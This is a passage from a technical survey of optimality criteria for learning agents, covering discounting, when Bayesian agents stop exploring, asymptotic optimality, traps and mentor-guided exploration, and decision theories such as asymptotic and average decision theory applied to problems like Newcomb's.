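| Deviation regret | Whether a given change of policy would have helped where the agent was | How the agent got there, and gains beyond its horizon |

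The choice between them depends partly on facts a designer can check. Average reward is a good main score if changes recur at a steady rate and the agent can recover from mistakes and will run for much longer than it takes to relearn. If the agent has a limited life or can fail permanently, total reward over its expected life is more informative. The two kinds of regret can then help explain a poor total.

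To settle more of the question, researchers could run several agents for their full intended lives, rank them by total reward, and check which measure had predicted that ranking early on. They could also test Kumar and colleagues' suspicion by comparing the early losses of agents with equal long-run averages to see whether they still differ much when computing power is limited. Evidence on complete agents is scarce. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) found no study in the work it reviewed that evaluates a single agent that keeps revising how it trades off present against future rewards, one goal against another, and risk against reward throughout a continuing life.

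## Can an agent learn to meet the criterion, and at what risk?

An agent that tries something new usually gives up some reward it could have received by doing what it already knows. How much reward is worth giving up depends on the criterion. In a world with traps, the agent can lose all the reward it would otherwise have received from then on.

### The untried arm

Suppose an agent can pull one of two arms on a slot machine. The familiar arm always pays 1/2. The untried arm pays 1 at every pull with probability 0.05, and otherwise it always pays 0. One trial reveals which kind it is. If the arm is good, the agent keeps pulling it, and if not, the agent goes back to the familiar one. The normalised discounted score of trying the arm at once is

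0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × γ/2

and the score of never trying it is 1/2. Trying is better only if γ is above 18/19, or about 0.947. An agent with γ = 0.9 leaves the arm alone. The familiar arm teaches it nothing about the other one, so it never changes its mind. If the untried arm is good, the agent earns half of what it could have earned at every step, forever.

The initial loss from the trial does not affect the long-run average, so trying scores 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525. Trying is also better under overtaking and Blackwell optimality. Its expected total is 0.45 lower after the first step, equal at step 19 and higher from then on.

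If the arm is good with probability p, the agent tries it when γ is above (1 − 2p)/(1 − p), which is 0.990 for p = 0.01 and 0.999 for p = 0.001. A higher γ makes the agent try the arm at smaller values of p, but for any fixed γ it never tries the arm if p is small enough. An agent with Hutter's quadratic weights, whose horizon grows with its age, eventually tries the arm for any p above zero. For p = 0.05, it does so at step 36 or 37, and both choices give the same score.

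### When a Bayesian agent stops looking

The agent in this example is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in. It updates those probabilities as it learns and follows the policy with the highest expected score. AIXI is an agent of this type whose prior covers every computable environment. Hutter conjectured that AIXI's score would approach the best possible one, at least on average over time. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it may not, and extended the result to every fixed prior.

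Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with γ = 0.9. One action always yields a reward of 1/2. The other yields 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never yielding a reward, 1/4 to it yielding 1 from the start, and smaller probabilities to later steps. Trying the second action once at the start scores 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first, so the agent should explore early on.

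Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that this action will ever yield a reward drops to 1/103. Even assuming that one more trial would succeed whenever success is possible, that trial scores at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts yielding a reward at step 200, the agent keeps getting 1/2 when it could get 1.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the general proof. Suppose a known action gives a reward of 1/2, while exploring leads to such a long run of zero rewards that the resulting score is close to zero. If the agent explored infinitely often, its predictions of its own score would become accurate, so it would expect a score close to zero when it explored. But it always gives some fixed probability to the true environment, where it could collect 1/2, so its best expected score can't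 fall that low. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some step. If exploring becomes worthwhile only after that step, the agent never finds out, and its score stays 1/2 below the best. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The agent makes no mistake by its own criterion, since stopping maximises its expected discounted score. Leike describes an earlier result of Hutter's for finite MDPs where the agent can always return to every state. In these, a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if its effective horizon keeps growing, because exploring the whole MDP takes up a shrinking fraction of that horizon. If the horizon is bounded, an unlucky prior can stop the agent from exploring enough.

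### Rewards hidden from the agent

Lattimore and Hutter asked in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) whether any other agent could do better. At each step, they measure the gap between the agent's normalised discounted score from then on and the best score still attainable given what has happened so far. For a given class of environments, an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps so far tends to zero in every such environment, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as the share of time they take up tends to zero.

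Their class consists of all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate. They prove that no agent that acts without randomising can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, under any computable discount function. The proof constructs an environment containing a reward that the agent misses because it has stopped exploring.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the environment gives a reward of 1/2 for going up and 0 for going down. Any 29 consecutive steps carry just over a quarter of the discount weight remaining when they begin, so when the agent starts a run of 29 downs, its value is at least 1/8 below optimal. A strongly optimal agent can start such a run only finitely often. Let T be a step after its last one. Now suppose the environment is changed so that, from T on, the 29th down in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every down after it.

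The agent never makes such a run again, so its experience is the same as before. It therefore behaves the same way and scores at most 1/2, while going down at every step would score 0.99²⁸, or about 0.755. The gap never falls below 1/4, so the agent isn't strongly optimal after all.

Weak optimality fails for a simpler reason if the agent follows a computer program without randomising. An environment can run the same program, predict the agent's next action, and give a reward of 1 only for the other action. The agent then receives 0 at every step when it could have received 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an environment is about as complex as the agent, and that the world in general doesn't appear to be so adversarial.

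With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no agent, computable or not, can be weakly optimal. The horizon at step t is t steps, so the agent may have to explore from step t to step 2t to find a hidden reward. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1/4. If the agent repeatedly explores for that long, the average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64. If it eventually stops doing so, the environment may give a reward of 1 per step only after a run of downs that long. Always going down would then score at least 5/8, while the agent scores at most 1/2.

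With geometric discounting the horizon stays fixed, so the agent can explore thoroughly in a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for this case. It keeps a list of all computable environments and usually acts as if the first one that fits its experience were the true one. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about ln t random actions. It explores for about 100 of its first million steps, but the bursts grow without limit, so they eventually cover any fixed horizon. No program can carry out this strategy exactly, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

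The guarantee holds only in the limit. In the example with γ = 0.99, no burst lasts 29 steps until more than a trillion steps have passed. An agent relying only on random bursts to produce 29 downs in a row would typically need around 10^20,000 steps. Leike notes that no useful bound on the learning time is possible for environments this general.

### What randomising adds

A deterministic agent explores at definite times, and its score drops each time. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t still explores infinitely often, but its expected loss in score at step t shrinks to zero as t grows. Because it never stops exploring, an environment can't be designed to offer a reward only after the agent's last exploration.

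In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a full horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected gap tends to zero in every environment to which it gives positive probability, whatever the discount function. The agent isn't strongly optimal, because once it starts a pointless search, it continues to the end of the horizon.

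The earlier paper *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids this problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. It doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. To complete one of 50 steps, it has to choose at random to continue at every step. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. The proof requires a bounded horizon.

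| Guarantee in all computable environments | Geometric weights | Weights 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, without randomising | impossible | impossible |
| Weak, without randomising | possible, but not computable | impossible |
| Expected gap tends to zero, with randomising | Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling |
| Strong, with randomising | Inq | not covered by Inq's proof |

An agent with a limited life may do worse with a method that has these guarantees. In an example based on one of Leike's, a familiar arm gives a reward of 0.999, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 stays with the familiar arm and gets 0.1 less reward than it would by always choosing the best arm. Thompson sampling gets about 50 less while it searches for the best arm.

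All these agents work with explicit models of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that instead predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that, for geometric discounting and for weights that fall faster, they can set AIQI's parameters so that its gap eventually stays at or below any given ε above zero.

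AIQI explores by taking random actions at a constant rate of at most ε(1 − γ)/10. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most one random action per 10,000 steps, and the agent has to predict its rewards over the next 917 steps. A smaller margin ε or a higher γ requires less frequent exploration, which slows learning.

The result also depends on a "grain of truth" condition, which requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on its behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device itself. AIQI also has trouble learning from a history that another policy produced. It picks the action that would be best if that policy took over afterwards, which may not be the best action for AIQI.

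### Certifying a Blackwell optimal policy

Asymptotic optimality uses a discounted score with fixed weights. Blackwell optimality is harder to learn because tiny differences in gain can reverse the choice between policies. Boone and Tuynman ask whether an agent can identify a Blackwell optimal policy in an unknown finite MDP, and whether it can tell when it has done so.

An agent can identify a policy that meets the criterion in the limit. The HOPE algorithm acts at random, estimates the MDP from the results, and recommends a policy at each step t. It compares policies on Veinott's criteria in order, treating differences of up to about t^(−1/4) as ties. Estimation errors shrink faster than this tolerance, roughly like t^(−1/2), so true ties eventually count as ties, real differences are eventually detected, and the probability of a wrong recommendation tends to zero.

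This can take a long time. If two policies' gains differ by 0.01, the tolerance falls below that difference only after about 100 million steps. Until then, HOPE may recommend the policy that starts better but has the lower gain. HOPE also isn't designed to earn reward while it learns, so the result only concerns finding a good policy.

An algorithm can stop and certify its answer only if its probability of error is below a chosen level, such as 1%, whatever the true MDP is. Boone and Tuynman prove that this is possible in finite time exactly when the MDP has a single Bellman optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other action in any state is better when measured by the policy's own gain and relative values.

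The obstacle is again that no test can establish an exact tie. If two slot machines both pay 1/2 on average, the agent can never certify either choice, although both are optimal. It can certify the better machine if the averages are 0.6 and 0.5. In general, when there are several Bellman optimal policies, arbitrarily small changes to the rewards and transition probabilities can make different ones the only policy with the highest gain. A unique Bellman optimal policy stays optimal in all sufficiently similar MDPs, and enough data will narrow the possibilities to those MDPs.

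The condition is the same whether the designer wants the best gain, the best bias or full Blackwell optimality, so settling for the best average doesn't make certificates possible in any more MDPs. Accepting a small loss can make them possible in more MDPs. For example, an algorithm can certify that either of the two equal machines is within 0.01 of the best average.

### Continuity and learnability

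In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) ask which objectives allow near-optimal learning from a limited number of trials. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any margin ε and error probability δ, some algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

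An objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two histories that match for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H and use a known algorithm for problems of fixed length. For a normalised discounted sum with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, H = 459 is enough for ε = 0.01.

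The long-run average isn't continuous in this sense. Two streams can match for a million steps, after which one continues with 0s forever and the other with 1s, so their averages are 0 and 1. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, so this doesn't settle whether the average is learnable, but a small example does.

Suppose a safe action pays 1/2. A risky one pays 1, but each time it has probability q of sending the agent to a state that pays 0 forever. If q is zero, always taking the risky action averages 1. If q is above zero, however small, an agent that keeps taking it averages 0 in the long run, and the best average is 1/2. No fixed number of samples is enough to distinguish q = 0 from a small enough positive q, and every policy falls short of the best by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

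Discounting makes the problem learnable because it gives the trap little weight in the score. With γ = 0.99 and q equal to one in a million, an agent that always takes the risky action scores 0.9999, even though it is certain to be trapped eventually.

Goals about what eventually happens, such as pressing a button at some point, can fail in a similar way. Yang and colleagues had already shown that objectives written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for such goals, are not PAC-learnable in general. Their positive result also assumes that the learner can return to the starting state at any time while it collects data, so a trap does no lasting harm during training.

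### Why a trapped agent passes

Most agents can't start again. Suppose that, with probability q, the untried arm is a trap that holds the agent and pays 0 forever. Trying it then has an expected average of 0.05 + (0.95 − q)/2, which is above 1/2 only if q is below 0.05. Under discounting with γ = 0.99, q must be below about 0.041. Trying the arm can now lower the average, and an agent with sensible beliefs can refuse to try it under either criterion.

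Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best score still attainable, so it doesn't count the loss from falling into a trap. Once the agent is trapped, every policy earns 0, so the gap is zero and the agent meets the criterion. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps.

Regret measured from the start does count the loss, but no agent can keep it low in every environment. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no clue which is which. An agent that chooses wrongly falls behind an informed agent by 1 at every step. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1/2 per step whichever action is better. Leike proves that Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes,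 an assumption this example violates.

### Exploration that ends in destruction

Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that asymptotic optimality can lead an agent into traps. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose score approaches the maximum possible. Under this assumption, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can recognise a situation that keeps coming up, then with probability 1 it carries out every finite computable plan from that situation infinitely often.

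The proof again uses a hidden reward. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only seven times. Another computable environment is identical until the agent carries out the plan an eighth time, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent's experience fits both environments, but in the second its score stays clearly below the maximum, even though one more attempt would have brought the maximum reward forever. An agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment therefore has to make that attempt.

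Suppose some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least 1%, and chances to carry it out keep arising. After 100 attempts, the agent's probability of survival is at most 37%, and after 500 it is less than 1%. In the long run the agent is certain to be destroyed unless the chances stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before that was true. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents when the chances arise in a steady fraction of steps.

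This is a strong result against asymptotic optimality as a design goal, but "incapacitated" is broader here than in ordinary use. If someone fences off the only cliff, destruction becomes inaccessible and the agent counts as incapacitated, even though it may still be free to do everything else. Cohen and colleagues accept that the formal condition can hold for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity.

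The argument also assumes that the agent takes every computable environment seriously, including one in which the eighth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight. Most people accept the risk of missing something enormous by never testing such an idea. A designer can accept it too, by ruling out such environments or by giving up the guarantee.

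AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks better given the danger of exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that exploring further isn't worth the danger. The agents that avoid Orseau's problem, including Thompson sampling and Inq, do so by continuing to test possibilities that a cautious agent would leave alone. AIQI's random actions carry the same risk, because AIQI takes them at a constant rate and so eventually tries every short sequence of actions, including any that would destroy it.

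### Making mistakes recoverable

Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other. Boone and Tuynman make this assumption because an agent can't learn about rewards it can no longer reach. The assumption is reasonable for a queue or a simulated game, but Cohen and colleagues object to relying on it elsewhere. An algorithm that wrongly assumes a simple form of noise often does only slightly worse than expected, but one that wrongly assumes it can always recover may fail completely.

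A designer can sometimes make the assumption true, for example by training the agent in a simulator. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children, whose parents let them risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. The child is meant to learn enough in a forgiving environment to recognise unforgiving ones later. The assumption doesn't cover whether an agent's experience in a simulator carries over in this way.

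### Learning from a mentor or adviser

Another approach is to have a mentor, such as a human expert, do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which normally takes the action that looks best given its beliefs. To explore, it hands control to the mentor and learns from what happens. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, the probability that it hands over control tends to zero, and its score eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. It may do better than the mentor, because it can combine what it has learned into a plan that the mentor would not have chosen.

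Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, Thompson sampling and a third asymptotically optimal agent. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were, but it shows that an agent can use a mentor's knowledge and still outperform the mentor.

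The guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current situation. If Mentee enters a trap while acting on a mistaken belief, the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe.

A supervisor who blocks dangerous actions as they come up would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the supervisor can recognise the danger. They doubt that a supervisor always can. A pilot may never fly a dangerous sequence of manoeuvres only because it is unfamiliar, and may not realise that it is dangerous when an agent begins it. Copying the mentor protects against such dangers even when the mentor wouldn't recognise them and so couldn't warn the agent.

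*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds regret itself, without assuming that the world is free of traps or that the agent can start again. The agent samples a possible environment from its beliefs, much as in Thompson sampling, but a separate routine decides which actions to delegate to an adviser. As Cohen and colleagues describe the method, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the adviser take it there, and the adviser must always have some chance of choosing the best action. The adviser therefore doesn't have to be an expert, but it must never lead the agent into disaster.

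Regret counts what the agent could have earned from the start, so this bound covers what Mentee's guarantee leaves out. But it applies only to MDPs with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, whereas Mentee's guarantee holds in any computable environment. Kosoy's algorithm also has to be tuned to a particular discount factor, so before the agent has learned anything about the world, its designer must decide how far ahead it should look.

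## Sequences of separate decision problems

In an MDP, an agent's action usually affects the state it faces next. Decision theorists more often study a single, isolated decision problem. To judge an agent that has to learn, some of them put such problems into an endless sequence and ask how well the agent does in the long run. Each problem may be a bet on a digit of π that the agent can't yet compute, or a choice that someone has already predicted.

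### Why judge an agent by its limit

Suppose an agent can take either a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, it should compute the digit and choose accordingly, which no real agent can do. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) think it should take the 0.6 if it can't predict such digits better than chance. But they don't expect an agent to know this from the start, and argue that no theory could give the right odds for every unsolved mathematical question. They require only that the agent learn, over many such bets, to value each one at 1/2.

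Repetition also helps when someone predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only a closed box, or take the box and another $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Philosophers disagree about what to do if the choice comes only once. In the discussion below Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argues that we can't separate this question from how the agent learned what the predictor does. If the problem keeps repeating, an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to take only the closed box, because doing so brings it the $1 million. According to a reply in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a long sequence also makes such problems fairer, because the predictor can learn the agent's policy from its past choices. The reward then depends on the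 policy and not on other details of the agent's program.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as proofs come in. No efficient trader who risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits by betting at these probabilities. So if late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

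### Choosing the best action for the current problem

Asymptotic decision theory uses a logical inductor to choose actions. It starts with a function that takes a policy and returns the reward an agent with that policy would get on the current problem. The agent estimates this reward for each policy on a finite list and copies the policy with the highest estimate.

*Where does ADT go wrong* describes how an agent that doesn't know the right function chooses from a finite list of candidates. The agent keeps the candidates that give the correct reward for its own behaviour and acts on whichever of these predicts the highest reward. If that prediction is too high, the agent receives less than predicted and rejects the candidate at the next check.

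Asymptotic decision theory works well in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains how an agent that learns from random trials goes wrong here. The predictor can't foresee the trials, so taking both boxes in a trial always brings $1,000 more than taking one. The agent learns to take both, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with $1,000 per problem. Asymptotic decision theory instead compares whole policies. Always taking one box brings about $1 million per problem and always taking both brings about $1,000, so the agent takes one.

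The agent's optimism is safe only because its list of candidates is finite. Suppose the list instead has a candidate for every n, in which pressing a button gives n electric shocks and then a reward of 1 at every later press. After each shock, there is still a candidate in which the next press gives a reward, so the agent keeps pressing forever even if the button only ever gives shocks.

The main criticism of the theory is that its original guarantee applies only if the agent's choices and rewards settle down, which in practice means that the best move is the same every time. Even predicting a sequence of bits such as 0, 1, 1, 0, … falls outside it. *Where does ADT go wrong* also argues that an agent of this kind would crash into a copy of itself in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Critics of this argument reply that repeated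 crashes should discredit the candidate that predicted a better result.

### Choosing the policy with the best record

Average decision theory replaces the estimate for the current problem with each policy's record so far. The agent has a finite list of policies and a margin ε above zero. Before problem n, it does the following:

1. For each policy on the list, it works out the average reward it would have earned on problems 1 to n − 1 by following that policy throughout.
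2. If some policy's average is more than ε above that of the policy it used last time, it switches to the better one. Otherwise it keeps the policy it has.
3. It makes the choice that this policy recommends for problem n.

The margin stops the agent from switching forever. Suppose policy X earns 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and policy Y earns 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so both average 1/2 in the long run. X's total is ahead by 1/2 after every odd-numbered problem, and Y's is ahead by 1/2 after every even-numbered one. An agent that always switched to the policy with the higher total would use X on problem 2, Y on problem 3, X on problem 4 and so on, earning 0 each time. But the lead in average reward after n problems is 1/(2n), which shrinks as n grows. With a margin of ε = 0.1, the agent last switches before problem 5, then stays with Y and averages 1/2.

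The guarantee assumes that each policy's average converges to a limit and that the sequence is tail-dependent. Tail-dependence means that if two policies make the same choices from some problem onwards and one has a limiting average, the other has the same limiting average. Under these assumptions, the agent's average converges to a value no more than ε below the best limit on the list.

To prove this, note that because the list is finite, there is a time after which every policy's running average stays within ε/4 of its limit. At any later switch, the new policy's running average is more than ε above the old one's, so its limit is more than ε/2 higher. The agent therefore can't return to a policy it has left, and since the list is finite, it eventually stops switching. After the last switch, no policy's running average is more than ε above that of the chosen policy, or the agent would switch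 again, so no policy's limit is more than ε higher either. The agent makes the same choices as the chosen policy from then on, so by tail dependence it has the same limiting average.

Under tail dependence, early mistakes don't affect the long-run average. Tail dependence holds if rewards are bounded and no choice affects the reward on any other problem, since a finite number of bounded losses doesn't change the average. It can also hold when choices affect later problems, for example if a predictor bases each prediction on only the agent's last 100 choices. It fails if the predictor bases every prediction on the agent's first choice.

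The first step of the procedure is demanding because the agent has to know what it would have earned from choices it didn't make. Average decision theory assumes that the agent has a reliable formal system for proving this. *Two Major Obstacles* shows why the agent can't rely on experience instead. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might believe that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, so, like the agent with the untried arm, it would never take the $10 and never find out that it was wrong. If the averages can be computed, but only slowly, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates instead, since these eventually approach the true values.

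### A wager on the digits of π

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* credits Wei Dai with a problem that shows what the average adds. In one version, a reliable predictor works through the digits of π. If a digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent can compute each digit before it decides.

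When the predictor asks for money, the agent knows that the digit is even. Paying costs $100 and brings nothing on this occasion, so asymptotic decision theory recommends refusing. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets nothing on the odd digits either. If half the digits are even, an agent that always pays when asked averages

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

dollars per digit. The actual digits after the decimal point give averages close to this:

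| Digits used | Even | Odd | Average from always paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | $6,970 |
| 100 | 51 | 49 | $4,849 |
| 1,000 | 484 | 516 | $5,112 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,748 | 500,252 | $4,953 |

An agent that always refuses gets an average reward of zero. If an agent using average decision theory has both "always refuse" and "pay when asked" on its list of policies, and ε is small, it pays. Asymptotic decision theory has trouble with this problem because the reward from "pay when asked" never converges, even though the policy is a fixed rule.

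The argument for paying is that an agent that didn't yet know the digit would want to program itself to pay, even if it later saw a proof that the digit was even. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it follows the rule it would have chosen before learning such facts. With an ordinary coin toss, an updateless agent can use the probabilities it had before the toss. According to *Two Major Obstacles*, no one knew how to do this with a logical inductor's beliefs about mathematics. Average decision theory uses the frequency of even digits in the sequence in place of those earlier probabilities.

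An agent that expects to refuse has a reason to rewrite its own program before it learns the digit. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that use versions of updateless decision theory would keep their properties over time. The same issue arises in poker, where a player who behaves differently with a strong hand reveals that the hand is strong.

### Which sequence a problem belongs to

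One objection to average decision theory, raised by its own author, is that its answer to a problem depends on the sequence in which the problem appears. If the sequence includes only the even digits, always paying averages −$100, so the agent refuses to pay, even though the request and the digit are the same as before.

Always paying has the higher average if fewer than about 99% of the digits are even. Most changes to the sequence therefore leave the answer the same, but keeping only the occasions on which the agent has something to decide does not. The author compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior, and suggests using the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to. A related complaint is that this leaves too much to the designer, because a capable agent should work out for itself which other problems resemble the one it faces.

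The author also objects that the agent ignores the permanent effects of a decision. Suppose that on problem 1 it can sign up for a reward of 1 on every later problem. It has no record yet, so it follows whatever policy it started with. If that policy doesn't sign, by problem 3 the record shows that signing would have been better. The agent then switches to the policy that signs, but the offer is gone and the agent earns nothing from then on. Tail dependence fails here because the two policies make the same choices after problem 1 but have average rewards of 1 and 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover traps, and in effect neither did asymptotic optimality.

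### Estimates that the agent has to live up to

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what the untaken options would have paid. On each problem, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

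- It doesn't overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards has a limit superior of at most zero.
- It rejects hypotheses only for good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. On the occasions when the agent rejects it, the total of rewards minus promises over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity.

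Neither condition alone constrains the agent's choices, since always estimating 0 satisfies the first and always estimating 1 satisfies the second. Together, they require the agent to estimate at least as much as the best promise that proves accurate, and to earn that much.

Suppose that on every problem, option A gives a reward of 1/2, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A on that problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses B then always gets 0. This is paradoxical for an agent that doesn't randomise and knows all the consequences of its program, because whichever option it knows it will choose, the other is worth more.

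No paradox arises under the two conditions. The hypothesis "take A and expect 1/2" never overestimates the reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. To avoid overestimating, the agent must receive an average reward of at least 1/2, which is possible only if the share of problems on which it takes A tends to 1.

The conditions also work when the best choice keeps changing. Suppose each problem offers either a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π or a certain reward that alternates between 0.4 and 0.7. If the agent can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2 earns more than it promises over many tests. A hypothesis that recommends the certain reward and promises its exact value earns what it promises. The agent must therefore learn to take the digit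 when the certain reward is 0.4 and the certain reward when it is 0.7. This averages 0.6 per problem, compared with 0.55 for always taking the certain reward.

Researchers who study repeated choices often require regret per problem to tend to zero instead. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this requirement can favour the worse policy. In one of their examples, option A is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses A, and option B is worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because B would have been worth 1. An agent that always takes B earns only 1/4 and has no regret.

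### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by running an auction on every problem. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. After each problem, every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i after problem n.

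The allowances to any one hypothesis add up to infinity, so a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the allowances to all hypotheses together total less than 24 over a million problems. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed this sum, so it overestimates by less than 0.000024 on average per problem.

In the earlier offer, suppose hypothesis 1 recommends A and promises 1/2, and hypothesis 2 recommends B and promises 1. Hypothesis 2 can outbid hypothesis 1 only after saving more than 1/2, and it loses its whole bid each time it wins. Its allowance over a million problems totals about 3.6, enough for seven wins. The agent therefore takes B seven times in a million problems, but it never permanently stops testing B.

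The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could repeat the agent's calculation, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent would then never test the hypothesis, because it never takes the recommended option.

### What the agent earns on average

Suppose that on each problem some option guarantees a reward, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the guaranteed amount. Then in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of these guarantees. If an option's rewards are random, or the agent lacks the computing power to distinguish them from random ones, the same holds with the expected reward in place of the guarantee. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take only the closed box.

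These results are about the problems the agent actually meets, even if its own choices made them worse. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately study the myopic aim of getting the highest reward on the present problem. Suppose the agent can repeatedly take 0.6 and get only 0.1 on the next problem, or take 0.5 and face the same choice again. A hypothesis that predicts 0.6 and then 0.1 is always correct, so the agent must learn to take the 0.6. It then averages 0.35, while always taking the 0.5 would average 0.5. An agent following average decision theory compares the two averages and takes the 0.5.

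The two theories also differ on the wager. Suppose a boundedly rational inductive agent settled on always paying. Refusing reliably brings $0 when the predictor asks, and the odd digits reliably bring $10,000, so the agent's estimates would have to be at least that high in each case. But it would lose $100 on every even digit, so it would overestimate by about $50 on average, which would violate the first condition. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the argument. The agent therefore can't settle on always paying, even though that policy averages $4,950.

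### What discounting or overtaking would require

All these guarantees concern the long-run average, which ignores mistakes made while learning. A guarantee for a fixed discount factor would have to limit those mistakes. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 problems carry 63% of the weight, so an agent that learns the best policy only after them may already have lost most of its attainable score. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds for logical inductors are poor, so those bounds couldn't support such a guarantee.

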